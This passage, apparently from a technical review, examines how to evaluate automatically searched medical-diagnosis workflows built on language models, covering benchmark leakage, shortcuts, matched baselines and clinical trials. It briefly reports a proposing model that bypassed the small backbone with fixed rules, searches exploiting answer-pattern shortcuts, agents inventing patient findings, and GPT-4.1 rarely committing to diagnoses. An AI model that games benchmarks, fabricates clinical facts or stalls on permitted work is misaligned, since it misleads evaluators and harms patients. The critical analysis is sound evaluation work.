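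Leakage through the backbone model's training is harder to check because providers rarely publish their training data. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Readiness* that many medical benchmark questions are publicly available online. The safest test cases are those made public after the training data ends, or never made public. A case from 2023 can still be a fair test of a 2026 model if the hospital kept the record private. Researchers can also generate new questions with MedEvalArena, a benchmark described in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026).

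The model that proposes changes to the workflow needs the same check. In the household simulation used by Ding and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed changes for much smaller Qwen models. For the two smallest, it wrote fixed rules that completed every task used in the search without calling the Qwen model. The evolved systems were also nearly perfect on types of task that the team had kept out of the search. Ding and colleagues think Opus may have learned the benchmark during training. In a diagnostic search, the proposing model could write details of a public dataset from its training data into a prompt, and checking the backbone model's training dates would not reveal this.

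If the test cases come from published case reports, a node that searches the medical literature during testing can find the original report, with the diagnosis in its title. This problem is easy to overlook, but the developer can guard against it by limiting the search to articles published before the report.

Developers who train a program to predict the scores of new workflows, as the AgentSwift team did, also have to watch for leakage between candidates, because successive candidates in one search are often near copies of each other. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* therefore puts all 20 rounds of an AFlow search in the same split.

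### Answers that don't depend on the patient

An untouched test set does not protect against a shortcut that also works on the test questions. In the maths test used by Ding and colleagues, 21 of the 35 search questions had an option stating that one of the other options was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and this option was always the right answer. All three programs found this pattern and wrote it into the prompt, the written skills or the code. With one of the resulting systems, a small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71.

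Medical benchmarks have shortcuts as well. Gu and colleagues gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*, each with at least one image. They then altered the questions in ways that should reveal whether a model had used the image. The results for GPT-5 were:

| Change to the questions | Number of questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
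|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, *JAMA* | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, NEJM questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, image shown | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The third row is the most informative because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer these 175 questions without the image, and random guessing would give 20%. Part of the accuracy above 20% came from the wrong options. When the team replaced all four with options from other questions, accuracy without the image fell to exactly 20%. GPT-5 may have recognised the original options from its training, or the wrong options may have given clues to the right one, since question writers tend to choose alternatives that resemble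 it. With the image, the same replacement raised accuracy to 90.9%, because irrelevant diseases are easy to rule out from the image.

The evidence on reordering is weaker. After reordering, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly without the image and eight more with it, so both changes could be mostly noise. The swapped images may have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 also chose the new correct answer about half the time, which it could hardly have done without using the image.

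GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the right response to a missing photograph in a clinic, but a search that maximises accuracy would count the refusals as errors and favour any prompt that made the model guess.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions after reasoning step by step. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points, from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini's fell by 16.2 points. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest fall, 38.2 points, to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points, but the article's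 text and table disagree on how much each of them lost.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the falls as a sign of pattern matching, because both versions of each question need the same medical reasoning. But the altered questions are probably harder in themselves, since a model has to rule out all the remaining options instead of just picking the best one. Comparing the models with doctors on the same 68 pairs would show how much of the fall the added difficulty explains. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning lost least, and newer models may lose even less.

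More recently, *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) altered the wording of cases given to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. When the team added contradictory information to 40 cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five where the other three models kept theirs. All four models recognised urgent cases equally well, so the changes in wording didn't affect every skill.

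These experiments tested single models. To learn whether a search has picked up a shortcut, a developer should run the starting and final workflows on the same altered test cases. Suppose accuracy rose from 50% to 60% during the search, but when every photograph is replaced by a grey rectangle, the starting workflow scores 20% and the final one 29%. Nearly all of the gain remains without the photographs, so the search has probably learned something about the dataset, such as which diseases are common in it. If each workflow makes four calls per case at one cent each, running both on 200 altered cases would cost \$16.

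The benchmark also determines which skills a search can improve. Clinicians who rated the question sets for Gu and colleagues judged the *JAMA* questions mostly answerable from the text, and removing the images lowered GPT-5's score by only 3.7 points. A search on those questions would do little to improve how a workflow reads images.

### Diseases outside the list

A workflow searched on the six-class skin set has no reason to learn to answer "none of these", because that answer is always wrong.

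If the validation set contains only diseases on the workflow's list, a search would remove even a node that can detect other diseases. Suppose a candidate has a node that checks whether the photograph fits any listed disease. On the validation set, the node flags 4% of photographs, and in half of these cases it overrules a correct diagnosis. Accuracy falls by 2 points, so the program discards the node. But the node would be well worth keeping in a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have an unlisted disease, because it would catch 70 of them and overrule a correct diagnosis in 18 of the other 900 patients.

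The developer has to put photographs of unlisted diseases in the validation set, because otherwise a node that can reject every listed disease won't improve the score and the search may drop it. The test set should contain different unlisted diseases, since the workflow may learn to recognise only those in the validation set and still give every other unlisted disease a diagnosis from the list. Bedi and colleagues' results suggest that many backbone models will have difficulty with this task, since the models in their study had difficulty rejecting every option.

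Differences in how common a disease is can also make a good workflow's results misleading. Suppose a workflow detects 90% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of harmless lesions. In a specialist clinic where 20% of lesions are melanomas, it flags 260 of 1,000 lesions and is right about 180 of them, or 69%. In a general practice where 1% are melanomas, the same workflow flags 108 of 1,000 and is right about 9, or 8%. The probabilities it reports, and any referral threshold based on them, also need adjusting for how common the disease is.

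An average can hide failures in small groups. If 10 of 200 test photographs show dark skin, the standard error for that group at 30% accuracy is 14.5 points, so the test gives almost no information about how well the workflow diagnoses these patients. The developer would need about 230 photographs of people with dark skin to reduce the standard error to 3 points.

Hospitals differ in their cameras, scanners and record-keeping as well as their patients. *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?* (2026) describes a coding agent that developed a classifier for abnormal cell divisions in tumour tissue. The classifier's macro-F1 score (the average F1 across the classes) was 0.855 on the validation set and 0.847 on the test set, which suggests very little overfitting overall, but F1 ranged from 0.694 to 0.807 depending on the scanner. Evaluations should therefore report the worst result for a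 hospital or scanner next to the average. In a more direct example from diagnosis, DxEvolve's stored lessons helped about half as much in a test on Chinese patients as they did in Boston.

### Whether searched workflows transfer

The most direct evidence on transfer comes from tasks outside medicine. *HierFlow* (2026) tested workflows on a different dataset from the one used to search for them, with GPT-4o-mini as the backbone model. The table compares AFlow's scores with those of a single plain call.

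| Searched on | Tested on | Plain call | AFlow searched on the test task | AFlow carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | GSM8K (school maths) | 87.39 | 91.18 | 89.38 |
| HumanEval | MBPP (programming) | 71.85 | 81.23 | 78.89 |
| HumanEval | HotpotQA (general questions) | 67.25 | 70.13 | 66.63 |

AFlow kept about three quarters of its lead over the plain call when it moved between two programming sets, and about half when it moved between two maths sets. It lost the whole lead when it moved from programming to general questions. MaAS showed the same pattern and scored 66.38 on the general questions. Both scores on the general questions are within about a point of the plain call, so "no better" would be a fairer description than "worse". These results come from *HierFlow*, which promotes a rival method that builds a workflow for each query, so they should be repeated independently.

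The results in *AutoRAS* (2026) are more encouraging. A design program trained on general-knowledge questions scored 56.38 on maths, compared with 57.41 for one trained on maths. On general-knowledge questions, the program trained on maths scored slightly higher than the one trained on general knowledge, at 83.66 against 83.01. The scores could also be this close because the design makes little difference on these tasks, so the comparison with a plain call matters here too.

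*AutoRefine* (2026) is a little closer to medicine because one of its five fields is healthcare and life sciences. It collected reusable procedures from past runs in one field and applied them unchanged in the others. Every combination improved on the baseline, by an average of 14.2 points within a field and 7.0 across fields, so roughly half the benefit was specific to the field. On the healthcare tasks, procedures from healthcare added 15.6 points, while those from other fields added 6.8 to 11.2.

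*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) tested a learned policy for deciding which evidence to gather. It scored highest on all three medical datasets (0.622, 0.683 and 0.653), ahead of the next-best method by 0.02 to 0.03. This is evidence that the policy transfers between datasets only if the same trained policy ran on all three. If the team trained a new policy for each dataset, the result still shows that the method works on all three.

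Changing the backbone model is another way to check for overfitting. *Failure-Driven Workflow Refinement* (2025) reports that its workflows also help models other than the one used in the search, and *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* successfully moved designs from GPT-4o-mini to Grok, Qwen and Gemma models. The second paper attributes this to searches repeatedly arriving at a small number of structures. Its system kept over 93% of its performance when random strings replaced all the operator names in the example workflows, so the arrangement of the operators seems to matter more than their names. Still, a workflow that improves a new model may not be the best one for it, as AFlow's loss of about four points on programming problems showed.

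*FlowSteer* (2026) reports gains on six backbone models, but it transfers the program that designs workflows rather than a finished workflow. That program is trained once, then builds a new graph for each model, using the model's feedback during the build. A hospital that switched models this way would get an untested graph with each new model, much as MaAS can produce one for each patient.

### What benchmarks are good for

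Benchmarks are still useful for rejecting bad candidates early, because they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. Suppose the starting workflow gets 30% of 200 cases right and a new candidate gets 15%. The gap is more than three standard errors, even if we ignore that both ran on the same cases. The test costs \$8 and can save the developer months of running a prospective study on a workflow that usually fails to recognise diseases in clear photographs.

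Some of the progress on benchmarks is real. Gu and colleagues found that newer models still did modestly better than older ones after the changes that disrupt shortcuts. Choosing candidates by validation score also helps on balance. Ding and colleagues found that the candidate that scored best on separate validation cases did better on the test set than the one that scored best on the search cases in 10 of 16 settings, and worse in the other 6.

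Rejecting a candidate can be a mistake if the benchmark is faulty. A strict comparison of disease names can give a good workflow a very low score, as may have happened to the simpler methods on the six-class skin set, so a person should read some of the supposed errors before discarding a candidate. A benchmark can also become too easy to separate good candidates from better ones. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese medical licensing exam, with no significant difference between any two. A search on those questions would choose between candidates mostly by luck.

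## Comparing the workflow with a single model

A workflow can score as well on new patients as it did during the search and still diagnose no better than its backbone model alone. The search can't show this, because it compares candidate workflows with each other. A developer has to test the single model separately, and the comparison can easily favour the workflow, which usually gets more model calls, more tools and more carefully written prompts.

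### What to hold equal

A workflow needs to be compared with the same backbone model used on its own. *MDIA* reports that its seven-node pipeline outscored OpenAI's reference systems when GPT-5.4 graded the answers. But the pipeline runs on Google's Gemini, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the pipeline and how much from the model.

For a fair comparison, the single model also needs the same tools and retrieved data as the workflow, which the baselines in the skin-disease study lacked. *Mapis* (2025), a study of polycystic ovary syndrome, gave single models retrieved reference material. GPT-4o with retrieval reached an F1 score of 78.88% on a public dataset, while the hand-built team MDAgents reached 67.80%. Another team, MedAgents, only matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval, at 87.16%. Tools can also greatly improve results without a team. *MDIA* cites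 a review of 20 clinical agent studies in which a single agent that could call tools beat the same model without tools by a median of 53 points.

Effort spent on prompts is harder to equalise. On the 862 difficult questions that Shao and colleagues collected, GPT-4o-mini scored 11.0% with a bare prompt, 19.7% when asked to reason step by step, and 20.1% after optimisation by SPO, a lightweight search method. The search gained 9.1 points over the bare prompt, but the instruction to reason step by step gained 8.7 on its own. A developer can treat the workflow and the single model alike by running the same search twice, once with all permitted changes and once restricted to the prompt of a single node.

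That leaves computing. If the workflow makes five calls per case, the single model should get five as well. The simplest way to use them is to send the same prompt five times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Suppose the model names the right disease with probability $p$ on a given case, and the five answers are independent. The right disease then wins a majority with probability

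$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{5-j},$$

which is 68% for $p = 0.6$ and 32% for $p = 0.4$. Voting therefore helps on cases that the model usually gets right and tends to hurt on the others, although two correct votes can still win if the three wrong answers disagree. This may be why Shao and colleagues, whose questions defeat most models, found no consistent benefit from voting. Calls also vary in length, so it is better to match tokens than calls.

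### OpenManus and its Llama-4 backbone

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, an open-source agent system that can browse the web, run code and edit files. Every variant used Meta's Llama-4 as its backbone model, and the baseline was Llama-4 alone. The paper reported accuracy, tokens and time together.

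Most of the tests used *AgentClinic*, in which the model under test plays a doctor. In Liu and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini plays the patient, supplies test results and moderates. The doctor has up to 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. Of the consultations, 214 come from MedQA exam questions and 200 from MIMIC-IV hospital records. The team also used the 862 multiple-choice questions in Shao and colleagues' benchmark, formerly called MedAgentsBench.

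| | Llama-4 alone | OpenManus, unmodified | With a physician-assistant prompt | With that prompt and a push to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA consultations, accuracy | 51.4% | 48.1% | 56.5% | 60.3% |
| Tokens per case | 14,576 | 92,954 | 142,316 | 168,957 |
| Seconds per case | 32.2 | 39.0 | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| MIMIC consultations, accuracy | 21.0% | 24.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Tokens per case | 14,885 | 102,604 | 184,227 | 217,425 |
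| MedAgentsBench, accuracy | 23.2% | 30.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Tokens per question | 276 | 29,150 | not tested | not tested |

(The article's text gives Llama-4 24.0% on the MIMIC cases, but only the 21.0% in its table fits the published interval and the reported gain of 7.0 points.)

On the MedQA consultations, the best variant diagnosed 129 of 214 patients correctly and Llama-4 diagnosed 110. The difference was not significant in a paired test corrected for multiple comparisons, and neither were the differences on the MIMIC cases. But the study was too small to rule out a useful gain. Treating the two MedQA scores as if they came from separate groups of patients gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 18.2 percentage points for the difference.

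The source of the gain is also unclear. Without its medical prompt, OpenManus did slightly worse than Llama-4 alone. It did better only after the team told it to act as a physician's assistant and added worked examples, and Llama-4 alone never received that prompt. The best variant also searched the web 2,049 times, compared with 264 for the unmodified version. MedQA questions are public, so some searches may have found the question itself. Choosing the best of three variants on the same cases also tends to overstate the gain slightly, because some of the differences between variants are due to chance.

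On MedAgentsBench, OpenManus's gain of 7.1 points over Llama-4 was significant (p < 0.001). OpenManus also scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1, which reached 28.8% in a single call, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.87). Manus, the commercial system that OpenManus imitates, scored only 16.1%.

The token counts make the significant result less impressive. OpenManus used about 105 times as many tokens as Llama-4. Llama-4 used only 276 tokens per question, including an average of about 147 for the question itself, so it can hardly have reasoned before answering. An instruction to think step by step might have closed much of the gap, as it did for GPT-4o-mini.

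OpenManus showed no clear advantage over Llama-4 alone on 120 consultations that included a photograph or scan. A variant of OpenManus with a medical-vision tool scored 27.5% when the image was provided at the start and 29.2% when the doctor had to ask for it. Llama-4 alone scored 25.0% and 30.0% in the same two settings.

#### Why GPT-4.1 scored 1.4%

GPT-4.1 was the best single model on the multiple-choice questions, but it correctly diagnosed only 3 of the 214 MedQA patients (1.4%) and 1.0% of the MIMIC patients, probably because it rarely committed to a diagnosis. In the consultations with images, it reached the turn limit without giving one in 93.3% of cases when the image came first and 94.1% when it came on request. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety restrictions. MedGemma, Google's medical model, did not give a diagnosis in any consultation.

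A score of 1.4% is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4.1's medical knowledge. If a developer had used GPT-4.1 as the baseline, a workflow that only added a demand for an answer on the last turn might have scored dozens of points higher. The baseline and the workflow should both get that demand, and the results should list unanswered cases separately from wrong ones, since a refusal and a missed melanoma have different consequences.

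Multiple-choice tests have a milder version of this problem. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that their grading program marked correct answers as wrong because of their format. Even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The researchers rewrote the program to accept the letter, the text of the option or both. Without this change, a workflow whose last node reformats the answer would gain points for formatting.

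#### Invented findings

Liu and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning and counted made-up patient replies and made-up results for tests the agents never requested. A filter, also running on Llama-4, was meant to keep these out of the conversation.

| Consultations | OpenManus variant | Inventions | Blocked | Consultations with an unblocked invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (214) | Unmodified | 728 | 532 | 149 |
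| MedQA (214) | Prompt and tools | 461 | 367 | 77 |
| MIMIC (200) | Unmodified | 788 | 574 | 138 |
| MIMIC (200) | Prompt and tools | 525 | 447 | 67 |

Even the best variant treated an invented finding as fact in about a third of consultations. The filter blocked 73% of the unmodified version's invented findings and 83% of the best variant's. The abstract's figure of 89.9% is higher because it compares all of the unmodified version's invented findings with only the unblocked ones from the best variant, so it also includes the effect of the better prompt.

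Accuracy did not differ significantly between consultations with and without an unblocked invention. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because an invention prompted the agent to gather more information. Their analysis covers only OpenManus, so it can't show whether Llama-4 alone would invent more or less.

### Rare diseases: four arrangements of GPT-5.1

*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (March 2026) tested four arrangements of a newer model, GPT-5.1, on 302 written cases. All four received the same case text and no tools, so the comparison isolates the effect of structure fairly well.

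| Arrangement | Calls | Score | Correct diagnosis appeared in the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 48.5% | not applicable |
| Hierarchical: three candidates, cut to two, then one | 3 | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Collaborative: three specialists and a chairman | 4 | 49.8% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial: proposal, criticism, rebuttal and verdict | 4 | 27.3% | 44.0% |

GPT-5.1 also graded the answers and gave half credit for a closely related disease. The hierarchical arrangement's lead of 1.5 points equals nine half-credits across 302 cases, and the paper gives no confidence interval or significance test for it. The paper also has no repeated-sampling baseline. The collaborative arrangement comes close to one, because three copies of the model answer independently before a fourth decides, and it gained almost nothing over the single model.

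The last column may explain why checking helped so little. The first node of the hierarchical arrangement listed three diseases, and the right one appeared in the discussion in only 54.0% of cases. Even if the later nodes had always chosen the right disease when it appeared, the score would have risen by only about 4 points. This limit is approximate because the count required an exact name, while the score allowed half credit. In the adversarial arrangement, the judge often accepted the critic's argument even when the first diagnosis was right.

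The differences in scores between kinds of disease rest on very few patients. The respiratory scores are consistent with a group of seven cases, and the urogenital scores with a group of eight. A search that used such data to choose a different graph for each kind of disease would mostly be fitting noise.

### MAI-DxO and the cost of tests

Those cases came with all their findings, but in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) made the model ask for them. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into consultations that begin with two or three sentences about the case. A second model reveals a finding only on request and makes up a plausible result if the published case doesn't contain one. A program prices every test, and each visit costs \$300.

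The team's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work. The table shows results for OpenAI's o3 on all 304 cases.

| | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone, minimal prompt | 239 | 78.6% | \$7,850 |
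| MAI-DxO with a budget | 243 | 79.9% | \$2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 249 | 81.9% | \$4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 260 | 85.5% | \$7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel got ten more cases right than o3 alone, which was not a significant gain, but it spent significantly less on tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The panel asked about that before ordering any tests and solved the case for \$795, while o3 alone ordered a brain scan, spent \$3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

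The baseline is a weak comparison on cost, though, because its prompt told o3 to ask for enough tests to reach a diagnosis and never mentioned that tests cost money. Adding one sentence about cost to that prompt might have produced part of the saving. A single model also plays all five doctors, so MAI-DxO is closer to a long prompt than its name suggests.

Only the combined panels were significantly more accurate than o3 alone, and they amount to repeated sampling, which means doing several independent runs and choosing between their diagnoses. A fair comparison would use several runs of o3 alone and make the final choice in the same way, but the paper doesn't report this. In a consultation, repeated sampling can raise the cost of testing as well as the cost of tokens, because each run may order different tests on the same patient. Nori and colleagues included the cost of every distinct test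 the combined panels ordered, and any method compared with them should have its costs counted in the same way.

The team kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until it had finalised its methods. MAI-DxO with o3 diagnosed 47 of them (83.9%) correctly, at an average cost of \$5,084 per case. This result gives no sign of overfitting, but the 95% interval runs from 72% to 91%, so it can't exclude a moderate drop in accuracy. On the same cases, 21 generalist doctors working without colleagues or search engines averaged 19.9% accuracy at \$2,963 per case. Every patient in the collection had a serious or puzzling disease, so nobody knows how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

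People designed OpenManus, the rare-disease arrangements and MAI-DxO by hand. In these comparisons, only the workflows that Shao and colleagues produced with AFlow and SPO came from an automated search. The results for the hand-built systems show what structure can add, but a search might find a better structure or one that overfits its validation cases.

### Does a stronger backbone make the structure unnecessary?

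One view is that a single model call lacks steps that diagnosis needs, such as asking for missing facts and checking a first impression. *MeDxAgent* (2026) supports this view. In simulated consultations, a baseline scored about 47%. Better prompts for the questioning node raised the score to 51.7%, questions meant to distinguish between the likely diseases raised it to 52.8%, and the full set of four agents raised it to 57.4%. Removing any one agent lowered the score. A single well-prompted model would have to match the last gain, from 52.8% to 57.4%, and better prompts alone had already produced a gain of about the same size.

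The opposite view is that a good model already does these things internally. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical argument for it. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything in the single model's prompt, and $M$ the messages that one node passes to the next. The nodes compute $M$ from $C$, so

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C),$$

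where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the skin workflow, the written description can't contain more about the diagnosis than the photograph does. A deciding node that receives only the description therefore works with less than a single call that receives the photograph.

The inequality assumes that the model makes full use of $C$, and it doesn't cover a workflow that fetches new information, such as a biopsy result. But a single model with the same tools can fetch that result too.

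Tran and Kiela tested the argument on general-knowledge questions that require linking several facts. They compared one agent with five kinds of team under the same limit on reasoning tokens, using Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 models. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent led the best team by only 0.3 points. Teams did better than the single agent when the limit was 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. A team that worked in sequence also beat the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the context with random words. A long hospital record with copied and contradictory notes may be a little like that altered context, but the researchers didn't test one.

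Medical studies offer mixed evidence that gains shrink with stronger models. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), one of the few diagnostic studies with a repeated-sampling baseline, reports that models already strong under simple prompts gained less from its framework. The baseline used only three samples, which may require much less computation than a team discussion. *Orchestrator Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System for Secondary Headache Diagnosis* (2025) also claims that larger models gain less, but its own figures fit this poorly. With a team and a prompt based on clinical guidelines, F1 rose by 0.063 for Qwen-30b and by only 0.037 for Qwen-8b. These gains reflect both the team and the new prompt, and the team brought no reliable gain with a simple prompt.

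Shao and colleagues found that a stronger model made most of the agent structure unnecessary, but perhaps not all of it. Called on its own, o3-mini scored 27.8%, about the same as GPT-4o inside various agent systems that cost 10 to 100 times more to run. Asking o3-mini to reason step by step raised its score to 32.7%, and using it in the multi-agent system MDAgents raised it to 35.1%. The 2.4-point gap between those two methods is about 21 of the 862 questions. AFlow was never run with o3-mini, so it is unknown whether a workflow found by automated search would improve a model of that kind.

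The way the questions were selected may also exaggerate these gains. Shao and colleagues kept questions that fewer than half of their tested models answered correctly. If o3-mini gets a question right on half of its attempts, the question is more likely to enter the set when o3-mini misses it. Any second attempt, by a team or by the same model, would then look like an improvement. Llama-4 wasn't used to select the questions, so this problem doesn't affect Liu and colleagues' result.

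The evidence for gathering more information is stronger than the evidence for having agents discuss it. Asking the right question or ordering the right test can give a model facts it could not get by reasoning. Discussion between copies of one model has produced small gains at best, and they level off quickly. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) found that three specialist agents produced better diagnoses than one, mainly by removing false ones, but that four to seven did no better than three. A developer who can make only one addition to a single model should probably add a tool rather than more agents.

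### Results with newer models

Most of these backbone models are well behind the current frontier. The newest one in a comparison that held the model and case data equal is GPT-5.1, in the rare-disease study, though the number of calls still differed. Warner and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on a collection of benchmarks that includes AgentClinic, but did not compare these single models with workflows. *MDIA* used a newer Gemini model but had no equal-cost baseline. Fixing faults in the software that ran its graph also recovered 3 to 4 points, more than many published differences between a workflow and a single model.

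No equal-cost comparison between a diagnostic workflow and a frontier model from the second half of 2026 seems to have appeared yet, so a developer who builds on such a model has to run one. The table below lists the results to collect. All rows should use the same untouched test cases and the same backbone model. The interval can be calculated with Wilson's method, and tokens, delay and tests are averages per case. For each baseline, it also helps to count the patients whom only the workflow diagnosed correctly and those whom only the baseline did.

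| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval | Tokens | Delay | Tests ordered | Unanswered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, plain prompt | | | | | | |
| One model with the workflow's tools and data, and an equally tuned prompt | | | | | | |
| The same, repeated up to the workflow's token count, most common answer | | | | | | |
| Searched workflow | | | | | | |

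## Validating the workflow with patients and clinicians

Only studies with live patients can show whether patients do better once doctors use the workflow, and few such studies exist. A workflow that scores well on stored cases may still not help patients, because doctors may ignore its output or follow it when it is wrong, and a nurse in a hurry may take worse photographs than those in the test set. Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, reviewed 43 studies of language-model agents and found mostly simulations and laboratory tests. Few of the systems had reached a clinic, and the studies rarely measured safety or patients' health.

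No prospective study of a workflow designed by automated search seems to have been published, so the evidence here also comes from hand-built systems, some much simpler than a graph of nodes.

### Five stages

The usual order starts where an error can't reach a patient and ends with routine use.

| Stage | Question | A reason to stop | Reporting standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen version on records from other hospitals | Does the workflow still find the disease elsewhere? | It misses too many melanomas at any one hospital | TRIPOD-LLM, STARD-AI |
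| Silent trial | Does it work on live data, in time for the doctor's decision? | Missing inputs, late answers or too many alarms | TRIPOD-LLM, STARD-AI |
| Supervised early use | Can doctors and patients use it safely? | A supervisor has to step in to prevent harm | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised or stepped comparison | Do patients do better than with usual care? | A safety board finds more harm with the workflow | CONSORT-AI |
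| Monitoring | Does it stay as good in routine use? | Missed diagnoses rise above an agreed limit | None of these four |

Before the stage begins, the team should set a numerical threshold for each reason to stop, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

A frozen workflow has to include the graph, every prompt, the exact backbone model, the image-search collection, any stored lessons and the referral threshold. Even in a careful study, the system can change partway through. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, a hand-built system that interviews patients by text chat. After 50 conversations the system had become too slow, so the team switched the backbone model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, but their results average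 two different systems.

In a silent trial, the workflow runs on current patients' data as it comes in, but nobody treating them sees the output. This avoids a flaw of stored records, which often include notes that the doctor wrote after making the diagnosis. The trial also shows how many alarms the workflow would raise on an ordinary day.

In a stepped comparison, every clinic eventually gets the workflow, in random order. This suits hospitals that won't accept a permanent control group. But patients' results also change over time for other reasons, such as the season, and the analysis has to separate these from the effect of the workflow. Changing the backbone model halfway through the study would make that much harder.

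### What a multi-step system has to report

The four standards in the table list what a paper must disclose, so a study can follow one fully and still have a weak design. The standards are mostly written for a single model with a single output, so a team testing a workflow has to extend them.

TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models, and lists the model version, the prompts and the settings as items to report. A report on a workflow with seven nodes needs to give these for all seven, along with the graph and the conditions on its edges. If a search program designed the graph, readers also need to know how many candidate graphs it tried and which cases it tried them on.

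STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers who follow it report how they selected patients, established the true diagnosis and handled inconclusive results. A workflow can fail to answer in more ways than a single model can, for example if a tool times out or a loop reaches its limit. These failures belong in the count of unanswered cases.

DECIDE-AI (2022) is a reporting guideline for early use with live patients. It covers how people worked with the system, what went wrong and what the team changed during the study. A switch like AMIE's would count as such a change. CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomised trials and covers which version ran, how the system handled poor inputs, what the doctors saw and how the output contributed to their decisions. It also calls for an error analysis, which for a workflow requires stored traces.

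### Two calculations to do first

The first calculation puts a formula to the earlier point that a positive result is right less often where the disease is rarer. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the workflow flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the workflow clears. If a fraction $\pi$ of patients have the disease, the share of positive results that are right is

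$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)}.$$

If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and half the patients in a test set have the disease, the share of alarms that are correct is $0.45/(0.45+0.05)$, or 90%. In a clinic where 2% of patients have it, the share is $0.018/(0.018+0.098)$, or about 16%. Doctors there would see about five false alarms for every true one and may well stop reading the alarms. For half the alarms to be correct at 2%, with the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach 98.2%.

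The second calculation concerns rare misses. Suppose the workflow finds all 100 melanomas in a study. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^{100}$. This is 5% when $m$ is 2.95%, so the study can't rule out a miss rate of about 3%. After $n$ cases without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 melanomas with none missed.

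If 1% of patients have a melanoma, a study needs about 10,000 patients to include 100 melanomas. A clinic that sees 40 patients a day would need 250 working days. At four one-cent calls per patient, the workflow would cost \$400 to run, but someone also has to establish that the other 9,900 lesions were harmless. Most of those patients will never have a biopsy, so they need follow-up, which takes longer.

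An archive of biopsied melanomas is a sensible place to start because it can supply 100 cases at once. But it contains few of the harmless-looking melanomas that both the doctor and the workflow are likely to miss, and a library of lessons drawn only from biopsied lesions has the same gap.

### Early use under supervision

The AMIE study is a good model for the third stage. AMIE takes a patient through five phases, from intake to a closing summary, with separate prompts for each phase. It also keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and of information it still lacks. Clinicians helped adapt the prompts. The participants were 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand.

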